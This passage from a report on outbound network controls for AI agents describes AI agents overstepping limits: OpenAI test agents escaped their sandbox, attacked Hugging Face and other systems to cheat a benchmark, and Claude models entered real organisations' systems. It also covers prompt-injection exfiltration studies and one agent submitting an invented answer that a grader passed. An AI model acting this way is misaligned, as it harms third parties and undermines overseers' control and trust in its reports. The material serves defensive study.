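The agent's other tools may bypass the network rules. In Claude Code, the sandbox and its allowlist apply to commands but not to local Model Context Protocol servers or the built-in web-fetch tool, which has its own permission rules. An email tool can also bypass the network rules, because the mail service delivers the message from its own machines. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* (September 2026) advises operators to set network rules according to where each tool's connection starts. Anthropic's solution is to run the whole Claude Code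 program inside a container or virtual machine, so that one boundary covers both its commands and its local tools.

The last path is the person who reads the agent's output. If a developer asks for a summary of the failing build and the summary contains the password, the developer may paste the summary into a public comment without noticing the password. The agent's network rules don't apply to the developer's separate browser. The operator can reduce this risk by keeping secrets away from the agent or searching its output for them.

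### Limits on outbound volume

An operator can also limit how much data leaves through permitted routes. The proxy that holds credentials for Maiti's agents limits the size of each request and how often an agent can send one. In May 2025, Anthropic described limits on outbound volume as part of its ASL-3 protections, a set of stricter safeguards for its more capable models.

Their value depends on the size of what the operator wants to protect. A large AI model might occupy about one terabyte (1 TB), or a million megabytes. At one megabyte (1 MB) per second, copying it out would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. The table compares that limit with one a hundred times stricter, using invented sizes for the other items.

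| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 MB per second | Time at 10 KB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large AI model | 1 TB | 11.6 days | 3.2 years |
| A million short patient records | 2 GB | 33 minutes | 2.3 days |
| A branch with some test data | 50 MB | 50 seconds | 83 minutes |
| A password | 20 bytes | Less than a thousandth of a second | 2 thousandths of a second |

Neither limit protects the password, and no workable limit could, because any connection that can carry a normal request can carry 20 bytes. The stricter limit gives the team time to notice that someone is copying patient records, but also makes the developer wait more than an hour for a legitimate push. It would barely slow the package download, because almost all of that data is inbound.

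The limit also has to apply to the organisation's total traffic. An attacker who controlled 100 sandboxes that could all read the model file, each sending 1 MB per second, could send out the whole file in under three hours. A single sandbox would take 11.6 days, but that delay helps only if someone monitors the traffic and can stop the transfer before it finishes.

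## What do tests and incidents show?

Two papers from 2026 compare allowlists with other defences for agents that read hostile web pages, and measure how often a secret gets out under each. In July of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents in their own security tests had entered other organisations' systems without permission. These incidents show how operators lost control of networks they believed were closed, and how much of the damage was repairable.

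### A small model and a hostile page

*Silent Egress*, by four eBay researchers, tests an agent that runs on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. The agent's only job is to summarise a web page. The text it works from already includes a made-up access key, and the page contains an instruction, presented as a routine security check, to send that key to an outside server.

The researchers placed the instruction in the page's title, its description, its body or the text of a link. The agent received the page directly or through redirects, and the instruction asked for the key in one request or in four pieces. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

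In 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%), the agent contacted the attacker's server. It never did so in 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked normal.

Splitting the key made the attack less reliable. The agent contacted the server in 238 of 240 runs when asked for the whole key at once, but in only 185 of 240 when asked for pieces. In some of those 185 runs, it may have sent only part of the key.

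The researchers acknowledge that their set-up favoured the attacker. The key was in plain view, the developer's instructions covered only how to call a tool, and nothing screened the page. They argue that larger models may be easier to attack because they follow instructions more reliably. Rahman and Kim found the opposite for plainly worded attacks. A Llama model of about the same size leaked in 19.5% of their trials, GPT-4o mini in 10% and GPT-4o in none.

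The 88.1% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a current product would leak. The finding about normal-looking answers is more likely to apply to current products, because any agent produces tool calls and final answers as separate outputs.

### Why the allowlist scored zero

The eBay researchers then tried eight defences, with 30 runs for each, against one version of the attack, in which the instruction was in the page's body and asked for the whole key at once.

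| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send the key | Runs in which the key left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| A prompt telling the agent never to follow instructions from web pages | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking the page as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| The prompt and the tags together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Block on suspicious-looking addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
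| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |
| All of these | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist's result of zero confirms that the software worked, but the test's design nearly guaranteed that result. The list held four domains, and the researchers deliberately chose an attacker's domain that was clearly not one of them. Software that blocks every unlisted domain will block that one, however the attacker words the page.

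The agent tried to send the key in 100% of runs, so only the network block prevented the leak. A harder test would put the attacker on a permitted site. The researchers note that attackers can use compromised legitimate domains or redirects from trusted sites, but they didn't test an allowlist against either.

The stricter prompt helped, but the agent still leaked the key in 20 of its 30 runs. With so few runs, a standard 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 49% to 81%, so the test can't show whether adding the tags to the prompt made any difference.

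The zeros for the two content filters are harder to interpret. A filter that checks a finished request shouldn't affect whether the agent tries to send one, but recorded attempts fell from 100% to 23.3% with one filter and to none with the other. The researchers suggest that the model sometimes rewrote the key, and that it avoided random-looking text while the filter was active. They don't explain how the model could have known about the filter, so for now these two results are weak evidence that content filters work.

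### The same leak in different words

Rahman and Kim tested six models, each running an agent that held a made-up secret. The agent's tools recorded what it tried to send without sending it. A trial counted as a successful attack only if the agent kept the secret when the page was clean and gave it away when the page was hostile.

The first tests used ten plainly worded kinds of attack. The second set used eight pages, seven of which presented the leak as a routine part of the job. The leak rate was much higher with the second set on five of the six models. It rose from zero to 40% on GPT-4o and from 22% to 86.2% on Gemma 2 9B. The sixth model, Mistral 7B, leaked about as often with both sets.

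Writing a new hostile page took some skill, but attackers can more easily adapt one that already works. Rahman and Kim wrote 13 pages with new pretexts, and none of them obtained the secret in 130 trials. When they took a working page and changed only its label for the secret, the page still obtained the secret in 10 of 40 trials with neutral labels.

The table gives the leak rate for each defence tested. The comparison rate is for the same model under the same attack without that defence, except for the two longer rules, which are compared with the ordinary rule.

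| Defence | Model | Comparison rate | Rate with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule not to disclose the secret | GPT-4o | 38.1% | 31.9% |
| Longer rule that lists forbidden behaviour and adds "in any form" | GPT-4o | 31.9% | 0% |
| The longer rule without "in any form" | GPT-4o | 31.9% | 48.8% |
| Filter for the exact secret, against disguised versions | GPT-4o | 56.7% | 50% |
| Filter that also decodes known disguises, against new ones | GPT-4o | 33.3% | 33.3% |
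| Separate input channel for untrusted text | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 38.8% |
| SecAlign, a training method | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 32.5% |
| Destination allowlist | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 0% |
| Isolation of the secret from the page | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 0% |

Instructions gave the least predictable results. The longer rule stopped every leak in 120 trials. When Rahman and Kim removed the words "in any form", the agent leaked in nearly half of the trials. An operator can easily add the longer rule but would be unwise to depend on it, since nobody can predict which wording will work with the next model or against the next pretext.

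The two filters failed, as described earlier, when the attacker used a disguise that the programmer hadn't foreseen.

SecAlign trains a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text. It stopped a standard attack in all 20 trials, while the model without this training obeyed the attack every time. SecAlign didn't stop leaks that looked like part of the task.

The higher leak rates for SecAlign and the separate channel may be due to variation between runs, since each figure comes from a single run. The same GPT-4o set-up leaked in 51 of 160 trials in one run and 64 of 160 in another. Still, neither defence brought the rate near zero.

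The allowlist's result of zero leaks is again true by construction, and Rahman and Kim label it that way. Most of the result for isolation, the split between a planner and a reader described earlier, is also true by construction. Rahman and Kim report at most one leak in 100 plainly worded attacks under isolation, from the planner, which holds the secret.

Isolation also preserved most of the agent's usefulness in this test. Nine of ten summaries of clean pages still named the main people or things on the page. But summarising suits isolation, because the agent can plan the work without using the page's contents. Isolation would probably hurt a coding agent more if it had to plan its work from the installation steps in a manual.

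Neither paper tests a secret with a legitimate use, such as the database password in the failing build, which must reach the database and nowhere else. An allowlist and taint tracking could give different results for such a secret.

Both papers also leave open how well complete products resist attacks. Rahman and Kim report that attacks on the ChatGPT product failed, but they had only 48 valid trials, so the true success rate could be as high as 7.4%. They also couldn't see which part of the product stopped the attacks.

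### One paper out of 39

There is little research on outbound controls for agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) sorts 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 into 17 categories, with six papers under access control, five under isolation, and only one under network egress control. That one describes a filter for messages between agents, which converts incoming messages to a fixed format and reduces outgoing ones to the detail the task needs. This is a different problem from deciding which sites a sandbox may contact.

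The count somewhat overstates the gap. Rashidi gave each paper a single category, and one paper in the isolation category covers restricting browser agents by controlling their web requests. The search also began with terms such as "sandbox" and "access control" and didn't include "egress" or "exfiltration", so it could have missed relevant work.

Even so, the review supports the criticism that researchers mostly test defences against attacks they designed themselves. None of the isolation or access-control papers compares the two kinds of method on a shared test. An operator who can afford either a better sandbox or finer permissions, but not both, can't learn from these papers which would stop more leaks.

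One paper in the review, ShellSieve, did test real rules. It collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and used a language model to look for ways around them. Depending on the kind of bypass, between 69% and 98.6% of the lists failed. These lists block commands, but a list of forbidden websites has the same weakness.

The review also describes a test of whether agents exceed their task when nobody is attacking them. Researchers ran four agent products about 7,500 times on harmless tasks. Claude Code took no unrequested actions when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, but took them at a rate of 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement. The hostile-page tests can't detect this kind of failure because they count only leaks that an attacker requested.

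### OpenAI and Hugging Face: restrictions that failed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, using 898 exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, the agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to obtain a hidden code, known as a flag. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do. No outsider misled the agents in this case either.

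The agents were meant to have little network access. In its first account of the incident, published on 21 July and updated later that month, OpenAI (2026) explains that the sandboxes had no direct internet connection. Agents could install software packages only through a service that OpenAI hosted, which had its own internet connection to fetch them.

The agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service and reached the open internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they also exchanged messages, although the company had intended most of its agents to work in isolation. They then gained access to several systems:

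- **Hugging Face**, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers, took credentials and obtained some private data.
- **Modal**, a cloud company, where they took control of an application that belonged to a customer.
- **Four accounts on four public services.** The agents relayed traffic through one, stored data in another and only read the other two.
- **OpenAI's own research network**, where they gained full administrator control of a cluster of machines.

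The damage at Hugging Face could have been wider. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the agents accessed only five datasets of customer content, all apparently connected with ExploitGym. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI says its products and customer data were unaffected.

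The agents were trying to cheat on the test. The test included 198 exercises that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed in their messages were among these. Most of the agents already had the flag they needed, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the test also checked how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this.

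Some of the effects were repairable, but reading and copying private data were not.

| What the agents did | Repair | What the repair can't reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupted OpenAI's package service | OpenAI rebuilt it and revoked the agents' credentials | The lost working time |
| Took over servers at Hugging Face | Hugging Face rebuilt them | The cost, which fell on another company |
| Took Hugging Face's credentials | Hugging Face revoked and replaced them | Anything the agents had already done with them |
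| Read private datasets | None | The disclosure |
| Copied private test data into a public dataset | Someone can delete the public copy | Any copy that an outsider downloaded first |

Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which summarises the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). Its staff struggled to tell malicious code from harmless leftovers of the test, so they rebuilt any system they had doubts about. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, this would be R3 at best, since recovery depended on an outside company and nobody had set a limit on the effort.

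Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards wrongly blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. The company switched to an open model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its network.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on signs that models were leaving their test environments. One internal team had seen forbidden internet access in late May. After the agents' activity crashed the package service on 4 July, security staff closed one known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. This got the service working again but did not keep agents off the internet. They had regained access by 8 July, the date OpenAI gives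 for completing the rebuild.

Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI received its first security alert on 19 July and linked it to the intrusion the next day, nine days after agents began exploiting Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI had a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of the monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to spot this behaviour while investigating the incident.

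Outsiders have checked only part of the account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the incident's events of 7 to 13 July. The evidence for the missed warnings and the later takeover of the research cluster comes mainly from OpenAI's own investigation, conducted with advisers such as the security company CrowdStrike.

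OpenAI made these changes:

- It shut down the research model mainly responsible, encrypted it and restricted access to it.
- It paused one kind of training for models that it planned to release, and on 26 August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold.
- It added network controls so that taking over one service should no longer be enough to reach the internet.
- It now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.
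- For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The incident is a poor measure of how an ordinary coding agent would behave, because these agents had instructions to attack software and lacked the safeguards that customers' agents have. In a later test, OpenAI found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

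The failure shows that default denial is only as strong as the services it permits. An open network would still have been weaker, because the agents wouldn't have needed to break out at all. The failure is a reason to put a second barrier behind every permitted service and to have someone watch the traffic. An operator could also fill a package store beforehand and then disconnect it from the internet. That would close this route, but agents would have to do without any package that nobody had foreseen.

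### Anthropic: access left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own cybersecurity tests. In *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, Tarre (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude might have obtained internet access and found that models had entered the real systems of three organisations. According to the breakdown quoted by Willison (2026), this happened in six runs, four of which affected the same organisation.

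Anthropic intended the models to have no internet access, and the instructions told them that they were in a simulation without it. But the test environments, which another company supplied, were misconfigured, so the models could reach the internet without bypassing any network restriction.

The false instruction probably made the error more dangerous. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Mexico Business News) reports that Claude came across real systems while searching for the hidden information and took them for part of the exercise. An agent that believes every machine it can reach is a practice target has little reason to hold back. But the belief doesn't explain everything, because the three models involved behaved differently from one another once there was evidence that the targets were real (Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security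 Evaluations*).

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The review covered every run that might have had access, whether or not the connection worked, so this rate does not measure the risk of leaving a network open. It is also a poor measure of the harm, because a single run was enough to enter an organisation's live systems.

The three organisations had to know about the access before they could undo any of its effects. The earliest case dates from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found all three cases by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that two of the three had not noticed anything. Those two had no reason to replace passwords or inspect servers until the notice arrived, and no later repair could make private again anything the models had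 already read.

Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review and then tightened its controls on testing and monitoring. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, also lists organisational changes and a temporary halt in training.

These cases support default denial more directly than the Hugging Face breach does. A working block on outbound traffic would have stopped the models from connecting to the three organisations, unless the models had also found a way through it. Anthropic first needed to confirm that it had a barrier in place, whereas OpenAI needed a stronger barrier.

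Checking that a sandbox has no internet access takes little work. Before each run, a program inside the sandbox can try to contact an outside address the operator controls, and the run can start only if the attempt fails. The operator should repeat the check whenever a supplier changes the environment. Telling the model in the prompt that it has no internet access is no substitute, because a prompt doesn't block connections.

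## What does default denial cost legitimate tasks, and what lowers the cost?

A sandbox can pass its connection check and still keep an agent from fixing a build. If the library it needs is on an unlisted site, the agent fails, looks for a substitute or waits for someone to allow the site. Someone also has to keep the list of allowed sites up to date, and people who find the blocks tiresome may switch them off or move to a tool that their employer hasn't approved.

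### Which work breaks?

How badly a task suffers depends mostly on whether the operator can name its sites beforehand.

| Kind of work | What goes wrong on a closed network | Can the operator list the sites? |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a package | The package, or another that it depends on, comes from an unlisted site | Usually |
| Looking up documentation | Many small projects keep their manuals on sites of their own | Partly |
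| Testing against a live service | The test can't reach the service, such as a payment company's test server | Yes, if the team knows which services its tests use |
| Signing in | The service passes the login to a second address, which isn't on the list | Yes, but the second address is easy to forget |
| Open-ended research | The useful pages are on sites that nobody has thought of | No |

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these failures on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. In the strictest setting, all traffic went through a proxy that permitted 205 domains commonly used by developers, with none added for particular tasks. The standard solutions to 36 of the tasks needed the network. They used 30 domains in total, and the proxy permitted only nine of them.

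Even so, the list alone made only one task impossible, because that task requires a Hugging Face dataset and no listed site had a copy. For every other site missing from the list, a listed one offered an equivalent. For example, when the proxy blocked CRAN, the main package repository for the statistical language R, an agent could get the same packages from conda-forge, another repository.

Substitutes were easy to find partly because the list of allowed addresses is so broad. It covers all of Amazon's cloud addresses and GitHub's site for public snippets, where anyone with an account can store files. The researchers' solutions fetched a blocked AI model and some blocked protein records from Amazon storage. An attacker could rent the same storage to receive stolen data, and a list narrow enough to stop that would probably break more tasks. Davidovich and colleagues measured how much the restrictions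 hindered tasks, not how well they prevent leaks.

### How many tasks fail?

Twelve agents, each a model paired with its coding software, tried every task three times under three settings. In the first, the agent had full administrator rights and an open network. The second removed only the administrator rights. The third added the 205-domain list, made most system files read-only and restricted the agent's privileges further. The table covers the 82 tasks that the researchers showed were still possible under the strictest setting.

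| Outcome | Open | No administrator rights | All restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Success fell by 7.4 points in all, but 5.6 of those points were lost before the researchers restricted the network. The list can therefore account for only part of the last 1.8 points, besides the one task that it made impossible. The list might lower success more on its own, because removing administrator rights had already taken away many of the agent's usual ways to install software. Davidovich and colleagues don't divide the effect among the restrictions.

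The averages also combine very different results from individual agents. Across all 89 tasks, Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least under the strictest setting, by 7.1 points, but its cost per task rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points, while its cost per task rose by only 21%.

The agents seldom gave up when blocked. Attempts that met at least one network block met 10.5 on average, while those that met at least one privilege block averaged 1.4 privilege blocks. Even successful attempts in the restricted setting used 26% more tokens, the pieces of text that model providers bill for, than when the same agent succeeded at the same task in the open setting.

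To see where the extra effort went, the researchers ran one agent 100 times on each of two tasks under the open and the strictest settings. Under the strictest settings, the median cost of a run nearly tripled on one task, while success stayed at 84%. On the other task, the cost tripled and success fell from 90% to 29%. Almost all of the added cost came from workarounds, such as building programming tools from source because the agent couldn't install the finished version.

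A workaround can also hide the failure. In one attempt at the Hugging Face task, which is to count the tokens in a dataset, the proxy blocked the download and the agent never counted them. It still submitted exactly the right number, possibly because the answer had appeared in its training data, and the automatic grader passed it. In ordinary work, a user would have no answer key to check an invented number against.

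The agents had no notice of the restrictions and got only a bare error message. A message that named the rule and a permitted alternative might have prevented some of the wasted effort, but the study didn't test one.

No one appears to have published an experiment that tests the same agent on the same tasks with open network access, access limited to an allowlist, and no access. Davidovich and colleagues come closest, but they did not test a fully closed network, and they changed file and privilege limits along with network access. The effect on legitimate tasks of moving from a broad allowlist to no network access is therefore still unknown.

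### Delay and upkeep

The checks take little time. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on a sandbox for agents, reports that the average task took 85.7 seconds without the sandbox and 91.4 with it, an increase of 7%. An optional gate holds each new secure connection until a tamper-resistant log has recorded it. With about 15 connections per task, the gate added 3.8 seconds. Waiting for a person to approve access takes far longer, especially if an agent tries to reach an unlisted site at night and nobody answers until morning.

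Writing the rules takes more work than running them. Anthropic calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs its own configuration. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that writing rules to check the contents of tool calls as well as their destinations required classifying 149 fields and writing 141 tests for 24 operations, or about six of each per operation. The first audit still found 18 problems, including missing limits on destinations.

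Contradictory rules can also block legitimate tasks. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), one component approved calls and a sandbox carried them out. The system wrongly refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%), although the first component had refused none of them. This happened because the first component allowed changes in the workspace and a temporary area, while the sandbox allowed them only in the session's working folder. A team could cause the same problem by adding a site to the agent's permission rules but not to the proxy.

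Stronger isolation can also make an agent less reliable and harder to monitor. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. If the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product was unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's main program outside it and left only code execution inside. The isolation also kept out the monitoring software that companies install on employees' computers, so administrators can collect logs afterwards but can't watch the agent live in the same way.

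### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

Many systems pause a doubtful call so a person can decide, instead of blocking it. Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often such pauses would interrupt harmless work by applying several rules to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. Of these, 1,046 came from AgentDojo, which tests agents in simulated workplaces where an attacker may have planted instructions, and 1,112 came from tau-squared-bench, which simulates customer service.

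No attack took place in 1,209 of the runs. In the other 949, the planted instructions succeeded 47 times, and Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of those successes to a particular action. The session guard in the table, described earlier, stops outbound calls once the agent has read data.

| When the software pauses | Pauses in 1,209 harmless runs | Attack actions paused, of 29 | Successful harmless runs with no pause, of 770 |
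|---|---|---|---|
| Only at high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 | 312 |
| At every write | 1,895 | 18 | 118 |
| When the session guard requires it | 1,904 | 29 | 119 |
| The same guard, with web visits treated as ordinary reads | 1,891 | 18 | 119 |

The guard paused all 29 attack actions, 11 more than the rule that asks at every write, with only nine more pauses on harmless runs. But both rules interrupt people often. The guard paused about 1.6 times per harmless run, and only 119 of the 770 successful harmless runs (15%) would have finished without a pause. Nearly all of these pauses come from asking about writes, since the simpler rule alone causes 1,895.

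The overall increase of nine pauses, or 0.5%, also combines results from very different kinds of work. In the customer-service runs, the guard and the simpler rule each paused 1,819 times. In the 97 harmless workplace runs, the guard paused 85 times, 12% more than the simpler rule's 76. Pauses rose from 34 to 47 on tasks in the chat service Slack but fell from 28 to 24 on office-workspace tasks.

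All 11 of the additional attack actions were also in Slack tasks. The guard paused them only because it treats a web visit as a possible leak. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web visits as ordinary reads, the guard did no better than the simpler rule. An operator whose agent reads messages and then opens web pages should therefore expect more protection and more interruptions than the average suggests.

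Waghmare and Sufi didn't rerun any agent. They kept counting after each pause as though the run had continued unchanged, but a real refusal might have ended the run or led the agent to try something else. They also left out the 18 successful attacks they couldn't link to an action, so 29 out of 29 isn't a prevention rate. The guard's allowlist was empty, and adding an organisation's usual sites could remove some pauses.

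### Approval fatigue

Pausing for approval protects the principal only if they read the request. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and its August 2026 figure was 97%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless.

Other figures from Anthropic suggest that carelessness is part of the explanation. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to run a single action. In the study in which testers refused just 13.6% of dangerous commands, they refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have had less reason to be careful than a developer would.

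Some users stop reviewing the agent's actions altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission checks. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands, and many of these permissions let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, so it can do almost anything. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, although they also interrupt the agent more often while it works.

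Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products and found that 15 ask for approval as the agent works. They point out that clicking "always allow" widens an agent's permissions, and that no product had a principled way to narrow them again. This loosening of controls is hard to measure beyond a single product. Anthropic's figures can't include employees who gave up on an approved agent and switched to an unapproved one, where the employer's network rules may not apply.

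### Can a closed network mean fewer interruptions?

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Without the sandbox, Claude Code needs the user's approval for most commands, because a command could change any file or contact any site. The sandbox limits file and network access, so most commands can run without approval, though contacting a new site can still trigger a prompt.

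This supports the claim that a closed network can reduce interruptions, but only compared with asking about each command. An open network with no prompts would interrupt people even less. The 84% reduction comes from the file and network limits together, and Anthropic doesn't say how much each contributed. The reduction probably also depends on the work. A developer who spends weeks on one project will soon have approved its usual sites, while someone researching a new subject every day may get a prompt for each unfamiliar source.

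It is also unclear whether people review the remaining prompts more carefully. An 84% reduction would cut a session's prompts from 50 to eight, which might keep the user in the more attentive early stage. But Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even at that stage. An operator should therefore treat the reduction as a way to save time and rely on the sandbox for protection.

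### Opening the network only during set-up

The cloud version of Codex goes offline once set-up has finished. When an agent is taken offline this way, a connection left open from set-up could still give it a way out. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training AI models, describes software that closes every earlier connection and applies the new rules before the agent's first command.

Under this arrangement, the agent can't download anything it later finds it needs. In the failing build, the error message might show that a library is out of date, and someone would then have to rerun the set-up with the newer version. Set-up is also risky because a malicious package can run code while the network is open, so the team should keep the database password out of the environment during that stage too.

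Operators may overestimate how often agents will need to download something. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers disabled web search for coding agents and told them not to go online, but did not fully isolate them because they might need to install packages. None of the agents tried to install anything, and the paper concludes that full isolation would have been sounder.

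### Local package mirrors

An organisation can also set up a mirror, a copy of a package store on a server in its own network, so that the agent can install packages during a task. The mirror will lack any package that nobody expected the agent to need, and if nobody updates it, the agent may install an old version with a known security flaw.

A mirror that fetches missing packages on request avoids both problems, but it needs its own internet connection. OpenAI's agents got out through such a connection in the Hugging Face incident.

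A package store may also supply something that the operator meant to withhold. *Avalon-M1* trains models by having them repair real programs, some written in Go. Go's public package service will provide any later version of these programs, including the one with the repair. The operators therefore had to block each program and its copies by name while leaving the rest of the store open. A company that wants to keep agents away from a particular package would need similar rules, which adds maintenance work.

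### Lists for a single task

Permissions accumulate less if each task has its own list of allowed domains, which expires when the task ends. In *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), a paper on testing coding agents, each task declares the domains it needs. By default, the agent can request only model output from its AI provider. This blocks the provider's file storage and web search, which run on the provider's machines and would otherwise bypass the proxy.

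The drawback of default denial is that someone has to write an allowlist for every task. The team could run a typical job with no secrets present and the proxy's blocking switched off, then draft the list from the proxy's log. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* also has a non-blocking mode. The team could instead ask a model to write the rules, but Wang and colleagues cite a system whose generated rules missed nearly 30% of the necessary restrictions. Omissions from an allowlist are safer because they only block access, but a model could still add a site that doesn't belong there.

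Even a short list of allowed addresses can permit too much. Claude Cowork's list has to include the address of Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that a file with hidden instructions and an attacker's access key could make the agent upload the user's documents to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was on the list. Anthropic now inspects traffic to that address and allows only requests that carry the session's own credential. This kind of fix keeps the service usable, but the operator has to build one for each service that accepts uploads.

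### Automated review of exceptions

A second model can decide on requests that no rule covers, so fewer of them reach a person. In Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code's auto mode, a fast filter examines each action, and a slower check re-examines whatever the filter flags. Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases of overeager behaviour and 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts.

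| Reviewer | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Exfiltration attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check cuts false denials from about one in 12 harmless actions to one in 250, but roughly triples the share of exfiltration attempts that get through. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. The software prompts the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

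Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has a similar reviewer. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. The 4% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, because it includes harmful actions that the reviewer was right to block and leaves out actions that an allowlist or sandbox had already settled. Gomes and McPeak don't report how many harmful actions the reviewer misses.

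The two reviewers also use different evidence. Cursor's reviewer can open files before it decides, so it can check what a script does, but an attacker could try to mislead it with text in those files. Anthropic's reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which protects it from hostile text in files and web pages but leaves it with less information.

Automated review seems to prevent more harm than tired users do. Anthropic had a model grade harm in Claude Code sessions that a safety system had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

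A reviewer that judges actions by what the user asked for is weak against attackers who deceive the user. In a planned test in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work but included a step telling Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 trials. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outbound traffic would have stopped this, because the instruction came from the user. Automated review is therefore better suited to handling exceptions to a closed network than to replacing a closed network.

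### Separating secrets from the web

Research agents need sites that nobody can list in advance, so an operator may prefer to restrict the information given to the part of the agent that reads the web. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates a planner from a reader, like the design Rahman and Kim tested, and adds ordinary software that checks where each piece of data may go.

According to Davidovich and colleagues, CaMeL lowered task success by several percentage points and used 2.8 times as many tokens. They report that Progent, a later system that sets rules for individual tool calls, kept most of the agent's usefulness. They also report that AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark, showed that defences with low attack success rates can still block a great deal of legitimate work.

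Splitting a coding agent into a planner and a reader works less well when the agent has to plan its work from a manual. If the planner needs only the recommended version of a library, the reader can return a single number, which leaves an attacker little room to insert an instruction. But if the repair takes ten steps, the planner needs the steps themselves, and an attacker could have written one of them.

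## What do governments and standards bodies ask for?

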